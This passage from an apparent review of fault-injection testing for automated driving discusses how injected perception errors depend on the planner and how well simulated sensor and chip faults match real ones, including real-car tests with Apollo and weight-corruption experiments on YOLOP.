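### Dependence on the planner

Injection results also depend on the planner and the scenario. In the intersection study, errors about the third car in the cross traffic reduced the odds of a collision to a quarter, probably because they made the controller choose a different gap. With other traffic or another way of choosing gaps, the same errors might cause crashes.

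Nascimento and colleagues reply that their method works with any planner because it changes only the planner's input. Developers can therefore reuse the test, but they have to run it again for each planner. This need not take much computing power, since all 18,356 simulations ran on one laptop. The results' dependence on the planner is also a reason to use injection, because severity measures computed from recordings cannot include the car's reaction to the fault.

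The field lacks a test of the same graded errors on several planners in the same scenarios. Jha and colleagues tested two driving systems, but Nvidia's drove only on motorways and Baidu's only in towns, so nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the road.

### Comparison with real faults and crashes

Simulated faults may not resemble real ones. Tian and colleagues addressed this by repeating some of their simulated violations with a real car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. For each fault, they selected ten violations, and they repeated the selection five times:

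| Fault | Violations that also occurred with the real car (average) |
|---|---|
| Covered lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Moved lidar | 80% |
| Turned lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% |

This is good evidence that many of the simulated hazards are real. But the researchers repeated only scenarios in which the simulated car had failed. They would also need to repeat scenarios in which it had not failed, because missing a fault that is dangerous on the road is a more serious error than a false alarm. The 94 sensor-damage routines of Possenti and colleagues would need the same check.

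For chip faults, Hegde and colleagues ran ten of their bit flips with the network on an embedded computer and the controller on separate real-time hardware. The car left its lane twice, as in the pure simulation. This confirms that the simulation represents the control loop well, but the faults were again bit flips inserted by software.

Real chip faults can corrupt many weights at once. In the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) disturbed the weights of YOLOP in patterns that imitate such faults. Disturbing a row of weights, or a pattern like shattered glass, damaged the output much more than disturbing a single point. Tests with single bit flips may therefore understate the danger, although Munir did not test the effect on a moving vehicle.

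Realism matters less for errors in the object list. To show that a planner cannot handle nine missed frames, a tester only needs to know that such a gap can occur, whatever its cause. But to estimate how often such gaps lead to a crash, the tester needs data from the road.

So far, comparisons with such data are anecdotal. Jha and colleagues note that one of their cases resembles a fatal Tesla crash in which the car ahead changed lanes and revealed another vehicle too late. Nascimento and colleagues list reports of missed obstacles from Waymo, Cruise and Zoox and of phantom braking by Teslas, but state that these do not validate their ranking because the reports do not account for how much the cars drove. They also found that, in US crash reports from 2021 to 2025, 35% of crashes of moving vehicles with alleged injuries happened at intersections. This supports their choice of scenario but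 not their collision odds.

None of these studies compares its predicted hazard rate with the rate in a fleet. To do so, researchers would need driving logs that record how often perception made an error of a given size and duration, and what the car did each time. Crash reports alone would not be enough, because they leave out errors that ended harmlessly.
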